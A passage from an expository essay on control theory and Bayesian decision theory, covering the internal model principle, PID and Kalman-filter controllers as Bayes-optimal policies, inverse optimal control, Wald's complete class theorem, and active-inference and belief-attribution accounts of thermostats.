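The integral term of a PID controller is the copy that constant disturbances require. Let x be the running total of error, so that x′ = e. When the error is zero this becomes x′ = 0, which is the equation for constants. In the earlier room, x settled at 0.5. In general, it settles at

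x = −d/(k·g)

so each constant disturbance has its own value of x, which the controller reaches without measuring d.

A designer could replace the running total with a fixed amount added to the proportional rule, such as o = 4e + 2. With k = 1 and d = −2, this brings the error to zero. But if the heater weakens so that k = 0.8, the room settles 0.125 degrees below the reference. With the integral term, x rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and the error returns to zero. The principle requires good control to survive changes in the plant because otherwise a constant that happened to suit one pair of values for k and d would be enough.

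Now suppose that the room's heat loss also rises and falls by one degree an hour over a 24-hour cycle. An integral term can't cancel this exactly. With c = 4 and g = 4, the room swings by about 0.06 degrees to either side of the reference every day. To remove the swing, the controller needs an oscillator, which consists of two more stored quantities:

u′ = v

v′ = −ω²·u + e

Here ω is 2π/24 per hour, and the controller adds v to its output. When the error is zero, u and v follow sine waves with a period of 24 hours. Any remaining error changes the size and timing of these waves until they cancel the effect of the weather. In this example, the daily temperature swing in the room dies away over several weeks. The oscillator cancels a disturbance completely only at the frequency the designer gave it. If the disturbance had a period of 25 hours, about half the swing would remain.

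The reason for the principle is clearest when control is perfect. The error is then zero, so a controller that responds only to error has zero input. Its output must still keep cancelling the disturbance, so the controller has to generate the right signal by itself.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a more general version that doesn't require the system to be linear. It describes the disturbance generator, the plant and the controller only by their possible states and a rule for what comes next. The proof has four assumptions:

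- **Stability:** wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches a condition in which the state of the generator fixes the states of the plant and the controller.
- **Perfect regulation:** from then on, the error is exactly zero.
- **Error feedback:** while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- **Detectability:** any two different states of the generator lead, sooner or later, to different states of the controller.

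Alfred Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* explains how the conclusion follows. If two different generator states occurred with the same controller state, error feedback would make the controller go through the same sequence of states forever in both cases, which detectability rules out. Each generator state must therefore have its own controller state, and the controller must move through these states in step with the generator. For example, if the weather cycled through night, morning, noon and evening, the controller would need four states that followed one another in the same order.

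Wonham can also derive error feedback, rather than assume it, if the other conditions continue to hold under a sufficiently rich set of changes to the plant and the generator. A controller that is perfect under all of these changes must use error feedback and contain a copy of the generator.

A reader of Harwood's explanation thought that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood partly agreed, but said Wonham also claimed that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they work as intended. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, doubt this. They find it hard to justify the assumption that the generator's state determines everything else, and they note that many control strategies violate the error-feedback condition. They also define a model as a mapping between two systems, which exists in the designer's description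 of them and need not be a separate mechanism inside the controller. With this definition, they can relate the principle to only a very simple kind of Bayesian filtering.

Even so, the oscillator is a model in Kennaway's sense. Its two quantities relate to each other as a daily disturbance relates to its own rate of change, and an engineer who inspected the controller would find what amounts to a 24-hour clock. The oscillator models the weather's rhythm but not the room, since k does not appear in its equations. The integral term is a borderline case, because it has only one number, which corresponds to one number outside the controller. Kennaway denied that PID controllers contain models, and could have classed the running total as a trivial model, like the thermostat's bent strip. But unlike the strip, which corresponds to the temperature it senses, the settled running total corresponds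 to a disturbance for which the controller has no sensor.

### Why a thermostat doesn't need one

The principle applies only to perfect control, which a proportional controller doesn't achieve because it leaves an offset whenever there is a steady disturbance. In the earlier example, the six-minute delay prevents the designer from raising the gain enough to bring the final error below about 0.13 degrees, but the owner would accept an error of up to one degree. The principle explains why an integral term can remove the offset entirely and a better gain can't.

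The on/off thermostat is also an approximate controller, but the principle doesn't cover it for a slightly different reason. If we define its target as the whole range from 20 to 21 degrees, it counts as perfectly successful whenever the room is in that range. But it then violates the error-feedback condition, because it has to switch the heater on and off in response to the room's temperature while the room is on target. Baltieri and colleagues give a more general case. When there is noise and the target includes a margin for error, the controller has to keep reacting to the noise to stay within the margin. It can't run on its own, so the proof no longer applies.

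To satisfy the condition, the thermostat would have to use open-loop control while the room was on target. A timer could do this in steady weather, but its settings would have to match how quickly the room warms and cools, and they would be wrong as soon as the wind changed or someone opened a door. The ordinary thermostat needs no such settings, because it switches when the room reaches each threshold.

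## When is a fixed rule what a Bayesian would choose?

An ordinary thermostat works without a model of the room or the weather. Steve Rayhawk replied to Kennaway that such a controller can still act exactly as a Bayesian with a full model would, given a suitable prior and loss function.

### Choosing the whole policy in advance

The agent that suspected an open window waited for the evidence, updated, and then picked an act. It could instead have chosen a policy beforehand, specifying an act for each possible observation. With two observations (a fall in temperature or no fall) and two acts (high or normal heat), there are four policies. The earlier probabilities give a 0.18 chance of an open window and a fall, 0.02 of an open window and no fall, 0.08 of shut windows and a fall, and 0.72 of shut windows and no fall. The utilities are again −1 for high heat with the windows shut, −3 for normal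 heat with a window open, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| High heat whatever happens | −0.80 |
| Normal heat whatever happens | −0.60 |
| High heat after a fall, otherwise normal | −0.14 |
| Normal heat after a fall, otherwise high | −1.26 |

The third policy is the best, and it prescribes the same acts as waiting and updating. This is true in general. Write a(E) for the act that a policy prescribes after observation E. The policy's expected utility under the prior is then

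EU(policy) = Σ P(E)·[Σ P(H | E)·U(a(E), H)]

where the outer sum runs over the observations and the inner one over the hypotheses. The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of a(E) under the posterior. The agent can choose each a(E) separately, so the best policy prescribes, after every observation, the act that an updating agent would pick.

Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, published the original version of this argument, and Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a short proof. Philosophers call updating by Bayes' rule conditionalization. The proof assumes that the agent can list the possible pieces of evidence beforehand, that exactly one of them will arrive, and that the agent will learn it with certainty. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, notes that some philosophers doubt whether all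 learning meets these assumptions, but gives a reading on digital bathroom scales as an example that does. A controller's sensor reading also meets them.

An agent can follow the best policy without updating correctly. In this example, high heat is the better act whenever the probability of an open window exceeds 25%, so an agent that went from 20% to 30% after a fall would do as well as one that correctly went to 69%. Under Pettigrew's version of the theorem, an agent that breaks Bayes' rule does worse in some decision problems but not all. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, obtained a stricter result by scoring the beliefs themselves, for instance by their accuracy. Every way of updating other than Bayes' rule then has a lower expected score. That result applies to a thermostat only if the thermostat has beliefs to score.

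A device could therefore carry out the best policy without computing probabilities, using a list that maps "fall" to "high" and "no fall" to "normal". Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that conditionalization looks bad when we judge it the way we naturally judge plans, but that being disposed to conditionalize is good. A device makes no plans, so only the claim about dispositions could apply to it.

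Someone still has to calculate the policy. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) identifies two major problems for expected utility theory: the agent must choose its policy before it starts to act, and the calculation takes a prohibitive amount of computation. After a thousand readings, the list of possible histories would be far too long to store, although in some problems a single line of arithmetic can replace the whole list.

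### A drifting offset

Suppose a machine cuts rods to length, and its cutter slowly wears and shifts. Let b be the offset, the amount by which the next rod would be too long if nobody corrected the machine. A dial adds a correction u, so the rod comes out too long by

z = b + u

The offset b changes by a random step w with variance q from one rod to the next, so b(next) = b + w. The gauge reading for each rod is y = z + v, where v is a random error with variance r. Both w and v are normally distributed (bell-shaped) and independent of everything earlier. The aim is to minimize the mean of z².

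A Bayesian agent with this model goes through three steps for each rod.

1. **Act.** Before the cut, the agent's probabilities for b form a normal distribution with mean m and variance P. The expected cost of a dial setting u is (m + u)² + P, so the best setting is u = −m. The agent can do nothing about the remaining cost P.
2. **Measure.** The agent knows u, so it can subtract it from the reading, and y − u = b + v is a noisy measurement of the offset. Bayes' rule moves the mean to m + K·(y − u − m), where K = P/(P + r), and reduces the variance to (1 − K)·P. Because u = −m, the new mean is simply m + K·y.
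3. **Allow for drift.** The next step of the offset is as likely to go up as down, so the mean stays the same and the variance grows by q.

The second and third steps are the Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a changing quantity, and *The Kalman Filter*, a textbook chapter, gives the same formulas for a single drifting number. For the next rod the agent again sets the dial to minus the mean, and the whole procedure comes down to

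u(next) = u − K·y

The target deviation is zero, so the error is −y. After each rod, the rule adds K times the error to a stored number, which is integral control. A device that follows the rule needs a dial, a gauge and one multiplication. It has no separate variable for m or P, but the number it stores is always minus the mean of the agent's current probability distribution for the offset.

The gain K does not depend on the readings either. The variance before each cut follows

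P(next) = P·r/(P + r) + q

which contains no measurements. It settles at

P = [q + √(q² + 4qr)]/2

With q = 1 and r = 2, this gives P = 2 and K = 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If the dial starts at 0 and the first rod measures 4 too long, the rule moves the dial to −2, in effect treating half the reading as noise. If the second rod then measures 1 too short, the dial moves to −1.5. The full Bayesian calculation gives the same setting. The second reading implies an offset of −1 + 2 = 1, and the mean beforehand was 2, so the new mean is halfway between them, at 1.5.

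An agent that starts out much less certain uses a higher gain at first. With P = 100 before the first cut, the gains for the first four rods are 0.98, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.51. The agent could calculate these gains before the machine starts, because they don't depend on the readings.

To see how much the choice of gain matters, substitute the rule into the equation for z. The deviation then follows z(next) = (1 − K)·z + w − K·v, and in the long run its mean square is

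(q + K²·r) / (K·(2 − K))

| Gain K | Mean of z² if q = 1 and r = 2 | Mean of z² if q = 1 and r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.57 | 3.14 |
| 1/3 | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 7.00 |

A gain of 1 corrects the whole measured deviation, so it feeds all the gauge's noise back into the machine. If the gauge is noisier than the designer thought and r is really 6, the best gain is 1/3 and the lowest possible cost is 3. The controller built for r = 2 keeps its gain of 0.5 and has a cost of 3.33, about 11% more.

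The third premise of Kennaway's argument is that nothing without a prior, predictions and a model can be reasoning in a Bayesian way. The rod controller has none of these as separate parts, yet no Bayesian with the assumed prior could achieve a lower expected cost. The premise can still hold if "reasoning" refers to how a device arrives at its output. But then Bayesians can reply that the controller succeeds, at least in this problem, because it follows a rule that is optimal under their theory.

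### Linear systems in general

The same result holds for a large family of problems, which engineers call linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG. In these problems the plant is linear, the cost grows with the square of the deviation, and the noise is normally distributed. Let x be the list of numbers that describe the plant's state, such as a position and a speed. In outline, the equations are

dx/dt = A·x + B·u + noise

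y = C·x + noise

and the cost is the expected total over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises both deviations and effort. A, B, C, Q and R are tables of known numbers.

The best policy has two parts. A Kalman filter keeps an estimate x̂ of the state, and the controller multiplies the estimate by a gain:

dx̂/dt = A·x̂ + B·u + L·(y − C·x̂)

u = −F·x̂

Here F is the gain that would be best if the controller could measure the state exactly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls this certainty equivalence, because the controller uses its estimate as if it were the true state. The division of the work into estimation and control is called the separation principle. F depends on the plant and the costs but, as Jones notes in *Elements of Stochastic Optimal Control*, not on the amount of noise. L depends on the plant and the noise, but not on the costs.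 The designer can compute both F and L before the first measurement. If A, B, C, the costs and the noise levels never change, both normally settle to constants when the controller runs for long enough.

The proof is similar to the first step of the rod example, where the expected cost split into (m + u)², which the agent could bring to zero, and P, which it could not affect. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, show that the general cost splits in the same way, into a term that vanishes when u = −F·x̂ and a term for the uncertainty of the estimate. They also describe a mistake in much of the early literature, that of assuming without proof that the controller's actions could not affect this uncertainty. If they could, it might be worth disturbing the plant on purpose to learn about it. With separate time steps, as with the rods, the agent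 can subtract the known effect of u from each reading, so a large setting of the dial is no more informative than a small one. The same conclusion holds in continuous time, but it needs a careful proof.

*Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) shows that separation still holds if the initial state isn't normally distributed, because it depends on the linear equations and the quadratic cost. The normal distribution makes the filter simple, and without it the best estimate may no longer be a fixed linear function of the readings.

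*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) explains that much more general problems also separate into an estimator and an actuator, provided the controller has the right data at each decision. In these problems the estimator has to pass on an entire probability distribution, whereas in the LQG case the mean is enough because the spread follows a schedule known in advance. This is why the LQG controller can be so small.

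### From estimates to PID rules

The earlier room, with dp/dt = k·o + d and k = 1, provides a second worked case. Suppose an agent reads the temperature exactly. It assumes that the heat flow d drifts as a random walk, and that rapid, unpredictable gusts also affect the room. Its cost is the squared error plus a quarter of (o + d)², the squared difference between the output and the amount that would cancel d. If the agent knew d, its best output would be 2e − d. It doesn't, so by certainty equivalence it uses an estimate d̂:

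o = 2e − d̂

The filter corrects the estimate whenever the room warms faster or slower than expected:

dd̂/dt = L·(dp/dt − o − d̂)

L is 2 if the hourly variance of the drift is four times that of the gusts. While the reference is constant, dp/dt = −de/dt, and o + d̂ = 2e, so the bracket equals −(de/dt + 2e). Adding this up over time gives d̂ = −2e − 4·∫e dt, and the output is

o = 4e + 4·∫e dt

This is the earlier controller with c = 4 and g = 4. The match also explains why it overshoots. With the running total at zero and the room five degrees too cold, the corresponding first estimate of d is −10, but the true value is −2. An agent that started from the right estimate would approach 20 degrees without passing it.

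A proportional controller corresponds to an agent that is certain that d is always zero and that only gusts disturb the room. Its estimate of d never changes, and its rule is o = a·e, with a = 4 if the weight on output is 1/16 instead of 1/4. In a room that actually loses two degrees an hour, this agent lets the temperature settle at 19.5. However long the chill lasts, the agent can only attribute it to an extraordinary run of gusts. A controller that stores nothing can therefore be Bayes-optimal under a prior that makes past readings useless for choosing the output.

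The derivative term appears when the plant has a speed as well as a position. O'Brien and Howe, in *Optimal PID Controller Design using Standard Optimal Control Techniques* (2008), take such a plant, add the running total of the position error as a third quantity, and apply the standard method for finding F. The best output is a weighted sum of the position, its running total and its rate of change, which is exactly the PID rule. If the device can't measure speed and has to estimate it, the result is a close relative of PID with a smoothed derivative. The integral term appears in their derivation because the designer includes the running total in the plant's description and the cost. In the room example, the Bayesian reason for the integral is that a disturbance persists and has to be estimated.

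Rayhawk had not studied control theory, but proposed a list of conditions under which a PID controller might be Bayes-optimal:

- The plant is linear and second-order (its state is a position and a speed, for example), and its coefficients never change.
- The controller's output can steer the plant to any state.
- All disturbances are white noise, meaning that each moment's disturbance is independent of the last.
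- The controller perceives the controlled quantity without error.
- The cost is the total squared error.
- The process has always been running and never stops.
- The prior for the reference is a random walk plus the running total of another random walk.

In this version the uncertainty is about the reference, as when a driver keeps changing the desired speed, and the integral term follows the reference's trend. Rayhawk thought that the conditions were sufficient but not necessary, and cited a worked example in a textbook by Robert Stengel. However, the conditions as stated don't determine the gains. If perception is perfect and output carries no penalty, a higher gain always tracks the reference better, so the best gain is infinite. Rayhawk made the same point about a proportional controller later in the exchange. The best gain is finite only if strong action carries a penalty, like the one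 on output in the room example. Rayhawk warned that with such a penalty a PID controller might need extra filters to be optimal.

### What the controller has to store

Statisticians call a summary of some data sufficient if it supports the same conclusions as the full data. For the rods, the dial setting is sufficient. The agent can recover its whole distribution for the offset from u and the schedule of variances, without the thousand readings that led to that setting.

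Rayhawk noticed that a PID controller may store less than this and still be optimal. Its integral term depends on the difference between the expected reference and the expected effects of disturbances, so it doesn't record either one separately. In the rod example, suppose the offset is the sum of two independent random walks, one from wear in the cutter and one from warming of the frame. A curious Bayesian would estimate the two separately. But only their sum affects the length of a rod, and the sum is itself a random walk, so the one-number controller is still optimal. However, a mechanic could not use that number to decide whether to replace the cutter.

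Rayhawk asked whether there was a name for a summary that is sufficient only for choosing what to do, and another reader replied that every sufficient statistic is sufficient only for some set of questions. Technical terms for such a summary do exist. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines an information state that is "sufficient with regard to the optimal control". A device must be able to update it using only its last value, the last action and the new observation. *Signalling and Control in Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) separates an information state, which is a full posterior distribution, from a statistic that is sufficient for the controller's strategies.

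Rayhawk illustrated the idea by imagining a full Bayesian taking over from an optimal linear controller in the middle of a run. The Bayesian would need the controller's stored state and the current readings. Records of earlier readings would not improve its performance, so the simple controller's state already contains everything from them that matters for action.

### When a dead band is best

An on/off thermostat does nothing while the temperature is between its thresholds, whereas the rod controller moves its dial after every rod. Inaction makes sense if each adjustment has a fixed cost, such as having to stop the machine. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) describes a result that Box and Jenkins published in 1963 for machine tools. The result assumes that the disturbance behaves like the drifting offset with noise on top, and that the cost is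 the squared deviation plus a fixed amount C per adjustment. The best policy is then to leave the machine alone while the forecast deviation stays between two limits, equally far above and below the target. When the forecast crosses a limit, the operator resets the dial to cancel the entire forecast deviation.

If we treat the forecast as drifting continuously, the best distance from the target to each limit is about (6·C·q)^(1/4). For the rods, suppose that stopping the machine costs as much as cutting six rods each six units out, so C = 216. With q = 1, the limits are about six units either side of the target, and the operator adjusts the machine about once in 36 rods. Because of the fourth root, C has to grow sixteenfold to double the width of the band.

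The result holds under several changes to the problem. In work that Del Castillo and Göb review, the limits widen towards the end of a production run, when few rods are left to benefit from an adjustment. A dead band can also be best without any fixed cost if the adjustments are inaccurate. *Impulse control of Brownian motion* proves a similar result for a manufacturer's stock that fluctuates randomly, where each correction has a fixed cost plus a cost proportional to its size.

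However, these rules adjust a setting that can take any value, and they compare the limits with a forecast, which the device has to store separately while the setting stays the same. A thermostat compares its thresholds with the latest reading, and its heater has only two settings, neither of which may hold the room at the target. Deng (2010) treats that problem in a thesis on heating and air conditioning, using a cost function that weighs control error against the number of switches. Such a cost function justifies a gap between the thresholds, but the best thresholds depend on how quickly the house warms and cools, so it doesn't justify using 20 and 21 degrees in all weather.

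### Why this Bayesian never revises the rule

Kennaway pointed out that a cruise control can't detect when passengers get into the car and make it heavier. Rayhawk had not expected it to, since one of the listed conditions was that the coefficients don't change. An LQG agent can't detect such a change either. Its prior gives probability 1 to one set of coefficients and noise levels, and no evidence can raise the probability of any other set above zero. Given that prior, the agent is right to keep the same rule forever.

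With the noisier gauge, for example, the readings have a variance of 9.33, but an agent that is certain of r = 2 expects a variance of 4. It will treat every surprising reading as chance, and its gain will stay at 0.5. If the agent instead starts with a prior of 99% for r = 2 and 1% for r = 6, the two hypotheses become equally probable after about 18 rods on average, and its gain moves from 0.5 towards 1/3. Its best policy then includes updating its rule.

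This weakens one piece of Kennaway's evidence. The thermostat beside the candle keeps the room five degrees too cold and never corrects the error, but a Bayesian whose prior gave candles zero probability would do the same. We can't tell from a device's behaviour in that one room whether it lacks any Bayesian structure or is following the best policy for a prior that excludes the truth.

However, the exact equivalence holds only for priors much narrower than any sensible engineer's. Engineers know that gauges deteriorate and cars take on passengers, so a Bayesian with their actual beliefs would leave some room for learning. For realistic priors, a fixed rule is usually at best an approximation to the Bayesian policy, although it may be a very good one. LQG designs in particular can be fragile when the real plant differs from the assumed one.

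### Where real gains come from

The derivations show that a Bayesian could have arrived at certain controllers, not that anyone did. King reports in *Practical Process Control Part 4 Tuning a PID Controller* that only 19% of engineers in a 2019 survey used any of the hundreds of published tuning methods, and that many still tuned by trial and error, usually stopping when the result was acceptable. ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, cites a 1993 article in which David Ender reported that 65% of a typical plant's controllers were poorly tuned, or deliberately detuned to hide other faults. *Tune your PID loops*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes its author's visit to a new plant where the contractor had tuned 10% of the PID controllers and left the rest at the supplier's default settings, which are the same whatever the plant and so can't reflect anyone's beliefs about it.

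Formal optimisation can also involve much trial and error. O'Brien and Howe tested their method on a ball that rolls along a tilting beam. They tried 11 combinations of weights in the cost function until the controller performed about as well as one designed by classical methods. Its total squared error was then slightly smaller (42.3 against 45.6), and it used less than half the control effort (14.5 against 32.6, measured by squared voltage). The weights were supposed to express what the designers wanted, but they were partly a means of adjusting the controller until the designers liked its response.

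Trial and error can produce nearly optimal controllers because performance changes little near the best gain. For the rods with q = 1 and r = 2, any gain between 0.33 and 0.71 keeps the mean of z² within 10% of the best possible value. An operator who turned a knob until the rods looked right would probably end up in that range without thinking about q or r. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that anyone did the Bayesian calculation.

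Economists had one forecasting rule before they had a prior to justify it. In 1956 Milton Friedman proposed that people forecast their income from a weighted average of past income, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each step back in time. The rod controller's estimate of the offset is an average of this kind. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, Friedman justified the formula only informally, as a plausible way to use past income. In 1960 John Muth worked out a problem for which the formula is the best answer, that of forecasting a random walk observed with noise.

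## Can every working controller be read as having beliefs?

Muth started with a rule that Friedman already used and worked backwards to a problem that the rule solves. Someone who wants to call every successful controller Bayesian could try the same approach, looking for a prior and a cost function that make the controller's rule optimal. Whether this always succeeds depends on how freely one may choose the prior and the cost function.

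### Finding a cost for a given rule

Inverse optimal control is the search for costs that make a given control rule optimal. Kalman (1964) studied this problem in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* He considered a linear plant that never changes, and a controller that measures the plant's whole state and sets a single output by a fixed linear rule. The cost is quadratic, with constant weights.

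The answer depends on a quantity called the return difference. Suppose an engineer cuts the loop at one point and feeds in a sine wave of frequency ω. Let L(iω) be the complex number that records how much the wave has grown and how far it has shifted after one trip round the loop, with the sign chosen so that corrective feedback at low frequencies counts as positive. The return difference is 1 + L(iω). Kalman proved that a stable rule is optimal exactly when

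|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω

Feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by the return difference, so an optimal rule never makes a disturbance worse at any frequency.

In the earlier room, where dp/dt = k·o + d, a proportional controller gives L(iω) = kc/(iω). The squared size of the return difference is 1 + (kc/ω)², which is always above 1. So every proportional controller whose gain has the right sign is optimal for this plant, and the cost it minimizes is the total of c²·e² + o² over time.

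Kalman's condition rules out some working controllers for the sliding block with a thruster. Let x be the block's distance from the mark and v its speed, and let the thruster accelerate it by o = −c·x − h·v. The condition then reduces to h² ≥ 2c. If c = 1, the derivative gain h must be at least 1.41, and at that minimum a block released from rest overshoots the mark by about 4% of its starting distance. With h = 1, the block overshoots by 16% and still settles on the mark, but no cost function of Kalman's kind makes that controller optimal.

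A wider choice of costs removes the difficulty. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that if the cost may also include products of the state and the output, every linear rule that responds only to the present state is optimal. It is easy to see how this can happen. Take the cost

(o + c·x + h·v)²

This expression contains the products o·x and o·v when multiplied out. The block's rule keeps the expression at exactly zero for any values of c and h, and so does the rule of a thruster wired backwards. If the cost function may also include derivatives of the output, Kreindler and Jameson's result extends to sufficiently smooth linear controllers that store quantities, such as a running total.

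A cost that only penalises departures from a rule gives no reason to want the rule. A cost derived from an existing rule can do more than that, though. The one behind the earlier PI controller (PID without the derivative term) included (o + d)², which penalised outputs that failed to match the heat loss. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) describes inverse optimality as a search for a cost that is "meaningful though not given a priori". For linear systems, it counts a cost as meaningful if it is the sum of a quadratic penalty on the state and one on the output.

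Different costs of the approved form can still produce the same behaviour, even if we ignore costs that are multiples of each other, as *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case* (2024) points out. With the block, for example, we can add any multiple of x·v to the cost without changing which rule is best. Since v is the rate of change of x, the total of x·v over time is −x(0)²/2 for every path that ends at the mark, which depends only on the starting point.

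### Finding a prior for a given rule

Kalman's problem contains no uncertainty about the plant. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald had instead fixed the cost and looked for a prior. In its simplest form, his complete class theorem is that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A rule is admissible if no other rule has an expected loss that is at least as low in every state of the world and lower in at least one.

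This form assumes finitely many states of the world and a known loss for each act in each state. The available rules must include randomized ones, and the expected losses of all the rules must form a closed and bounded set.

The four heating policies from the open-window example show how it works. Losses here are the earlier utilities with the sign reversed.

| Policy | Expected loss, window open | Expected loss, windows shut | Best if the prior for an open window is |
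|---|---|---|---|
| High heat whatever happens | 0 | 1 | above 75% |
| High heat after a fall, otherwise normal | 0.3 | 0.1 | between 3.6% and 75% |
| Normal heat whatever happens | 3 | 0 | below 3.6% |
| Normal heat after a fall, otherwise high | 2.7 | 0.9 | never |

The last policy is inadmissible, because the second has a lower loss in both columns. We can see why the others must have priors by plotting each policy as a point with its two losses as coordinates. Tossing a coin between policies fills in the region between the points. An admissible policy lies on the lower left edge of this region, so a straight line can touch the region there without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities. With more states of the world, a plane replaces the line.

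According to the table, a heater with no sensor, stuck on normal, is Bayes-optimal for anyone who thinks open windows are rare enough. The theorem is therefore little help in understanding how a device works.

It also doesn't cover every controller that works. For the rods, suppose the drift variance q is 1 and the gauge's noise variance r can only be 2 or 6. A gain of 1/4 then does worse than a gain of 1/3 in both cases, so it is inadmissible, even though the rods might be good enough to sell. But this result depends on which gauges the observer considers possible. If the observer adds a third, with r = 12, a gain of 1/4 is the best one for that gauge, and so is Bayes-optimal for a prior that is certain r = 12.

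A real controller's unknowns, such as the heater's strength, usually have infinitely many possible values. The theorem then requires further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of Bayes-optimal ones.

### Why behaviour doesn't fix both

If neither the prior nor the utilities are known in advance, behaviour can't determine both. Expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so a larger probability can make up for a smaller stake. The agent in the heating example thought there was a 20% chance of an open window and gave a cold house a utility of −3. Another agent might put the chance at 3/7 (about 43%) and give a cold house a utility of −1. Given the same evidence, both would always choose the same heat.

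The same thing happens with the PI controller. The earlier agent in the room used the rule o = a·e − d̂, where the number a came from its cost and d̂ was its estimate of the heat flow. The speed L at which it corrected the estimate came from its beliefs about how quickly the heat flow drifts. Following the same steps with other values of a and L gives

o = (a + L)·e + a·L·∫e dt

The controller o = 5e + 4·∫e dt fits two agents equally well. One has a = 4 and L = 1, so it cares a lot about the temperature and expects the heat flow to drift slowly. The other has a = 1 and L = 4, so it cares less and expects rapid drift. If the room is five degrees too cold and the running total is zero, the first agent estimates the heat flow at −5 degrees an hour and the second at −20. Both agents produce the same output, and nothing stored in the controller favours either estimate.

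Some theorists accept this and express preferences as beliefs from the start. van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch (2021), in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control*, turn a cost into a "goal prior", a probability distribution proportional to

exp(−λ × total cost)

where λ is a scaling factor. With λ = 1, a cost of 2·(p − 20)² becomes a normal distribution for the temperature, centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree. They prove that LQG control is a special case of their method. The price is that "prior" now covers both what an agent expects and what it wants.

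### PID control as active inference

Their method belongs to active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as two ways of making observations less surprising. The surprise of an observation ψ is −ln p(ψ), where p(ψ) is its probability under the agent's model. Surprise is usually too hard to compute, so the agent instead lowers an upper bound on it, the variational free energy F. It can do this by changing its estimates to fit the observations, or by acting to bring the observations closer to its estimates.

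Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derived the PID rule from this theory. They start with an agent that tracks a quantity, such as a car's speed, together with its first and second rates of change. Several simplifications then lead to PID:

- The agent's beliefs form a normal distribution around its best estimate (the Laplace approximation).
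- Its model of the world is linear, with normally distributed noise that is smooth enough to have rates of change.
- The model has the speed returning to a value η at a rate α, and the agent is certain of η, which is the reference.
- The agent gives its sensors little weight compared with this expected return to η.
- The rate α is enormous (100,000 in the simulations), so the estimate of the speed settles at η.
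- The agent assumes that one unit of action changes the measured speed, its rate of change and the rate of change of that by one unit each.

Under these assumptions, the action that lowers F follows

da/dt ≈ π₀·e + π₁·de/dt + π₂·d²e/dt²

where a is the action and e = η − ψ is the ordinary error. Adding this up over time gives a PID rule with π₁ as the proportional gain, π₀ as the integral gain and π₂ as the derivative gain. Each π is a precision, the inverse of a variance, and stands for how far the agent trusts its measurement of the speed or of one of the rates of change.

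The last assumption can't be literally true of a car. Baltieri and Buckley accept this, and reply that a model needn't describe the plant perfectly to control it adequately. The assumptions about the estimate are harder to reconcile with the idea of belief. By the end of the derivation, the agent's estimate of its speed is the target speed, whatever the speedometer reads, so the evidence affects only the action. In the previous section, the controller's estimate of the heat flow at least changed with the evidence.

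The derivation lets a designer tune the response to a new target separately from the response to wind or hills. It also provides a way to adjust the gains automatically. Baltieri and Buckley simulated 20 cars with poorly chosen gains. After a period of adjustment, the cars recovered from a sudden disturbance with less accumulated error, but their speeds varied more and were more sensitive to measurement noise. In later slides, *A Bayesian perspective on classical control*, Baltieri proposed extending the approach to other criteria for designing controllers.

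Baltieri and Buckley also cite Wald's complete class theorem as showing that any criterion of optimality can become a prior. That claim goes beyond the theorem, which takes the loss function as fixed and covers only admissible rules. One can write any loss function as a goal prior, but this result depends on what one agrees to call a prior.

### The theorem for embodied agents

Virgo and colleagues ask when an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to a controller. They conclude, without looking for a cost function, that this is possible whenever the controller does its job. In their setting, time moves in steps and nothing is random. At each step, the controller acts according to its internal state, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading may change the controller's state.

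One example is a thermostat with whole-number temperatures. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the reading falls to 19 and off when it rises to 22. The thermostat's internal state is either "on" or "off".

1. The observer chooses a good set, G, which contains every combination of controller state and environment state that counts as success. Here let it be all combinations with a temperature from 19 to 22, which makes eight.
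2. The observer finds a regulating set, R. This is a part of G, with at least one member, that the system never leaves once it is inside. Two of the eight combinations have to go. If the heater is on at 22, the room reaches 23, and if it is off at 19, the room falls to 18. The other six form a cycle: the room warms from 19 to 22 with the heater on, then cools back to 19 with it off.
3. For each controller state, the observer lists the environment states that accompany it in R. This is the belief map, a kind of interpretation map. The attributed beliefs are that the temperature is in {19, 20, 21} when the heater is on and in {20, 21, 22} when it is off.
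4. The observer does the same with G to get the attributed goal. In this example the goal is {19, 20, 21, 22} in both states.

The beliefs also have to change sensibly as readings arrive. Let B be the set of states that an agent thinks possible before it takes action a and gets reading s. Someone reasoning perfectly would then be left with

update(B, a, s) = all states y′ that some y in B could lead to, given action a and reading s

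Virgo and colleagues require the next attributed belief to contain this whole set, but it may contain other states as well. In other words, the agent may forget things, as long as it never rules out a possibility without good reason. The thermostat forgets at every step:

| Heater and temperature before | New reading | Perfect reasoning leaves | Heater afterwards | Attributed belief |
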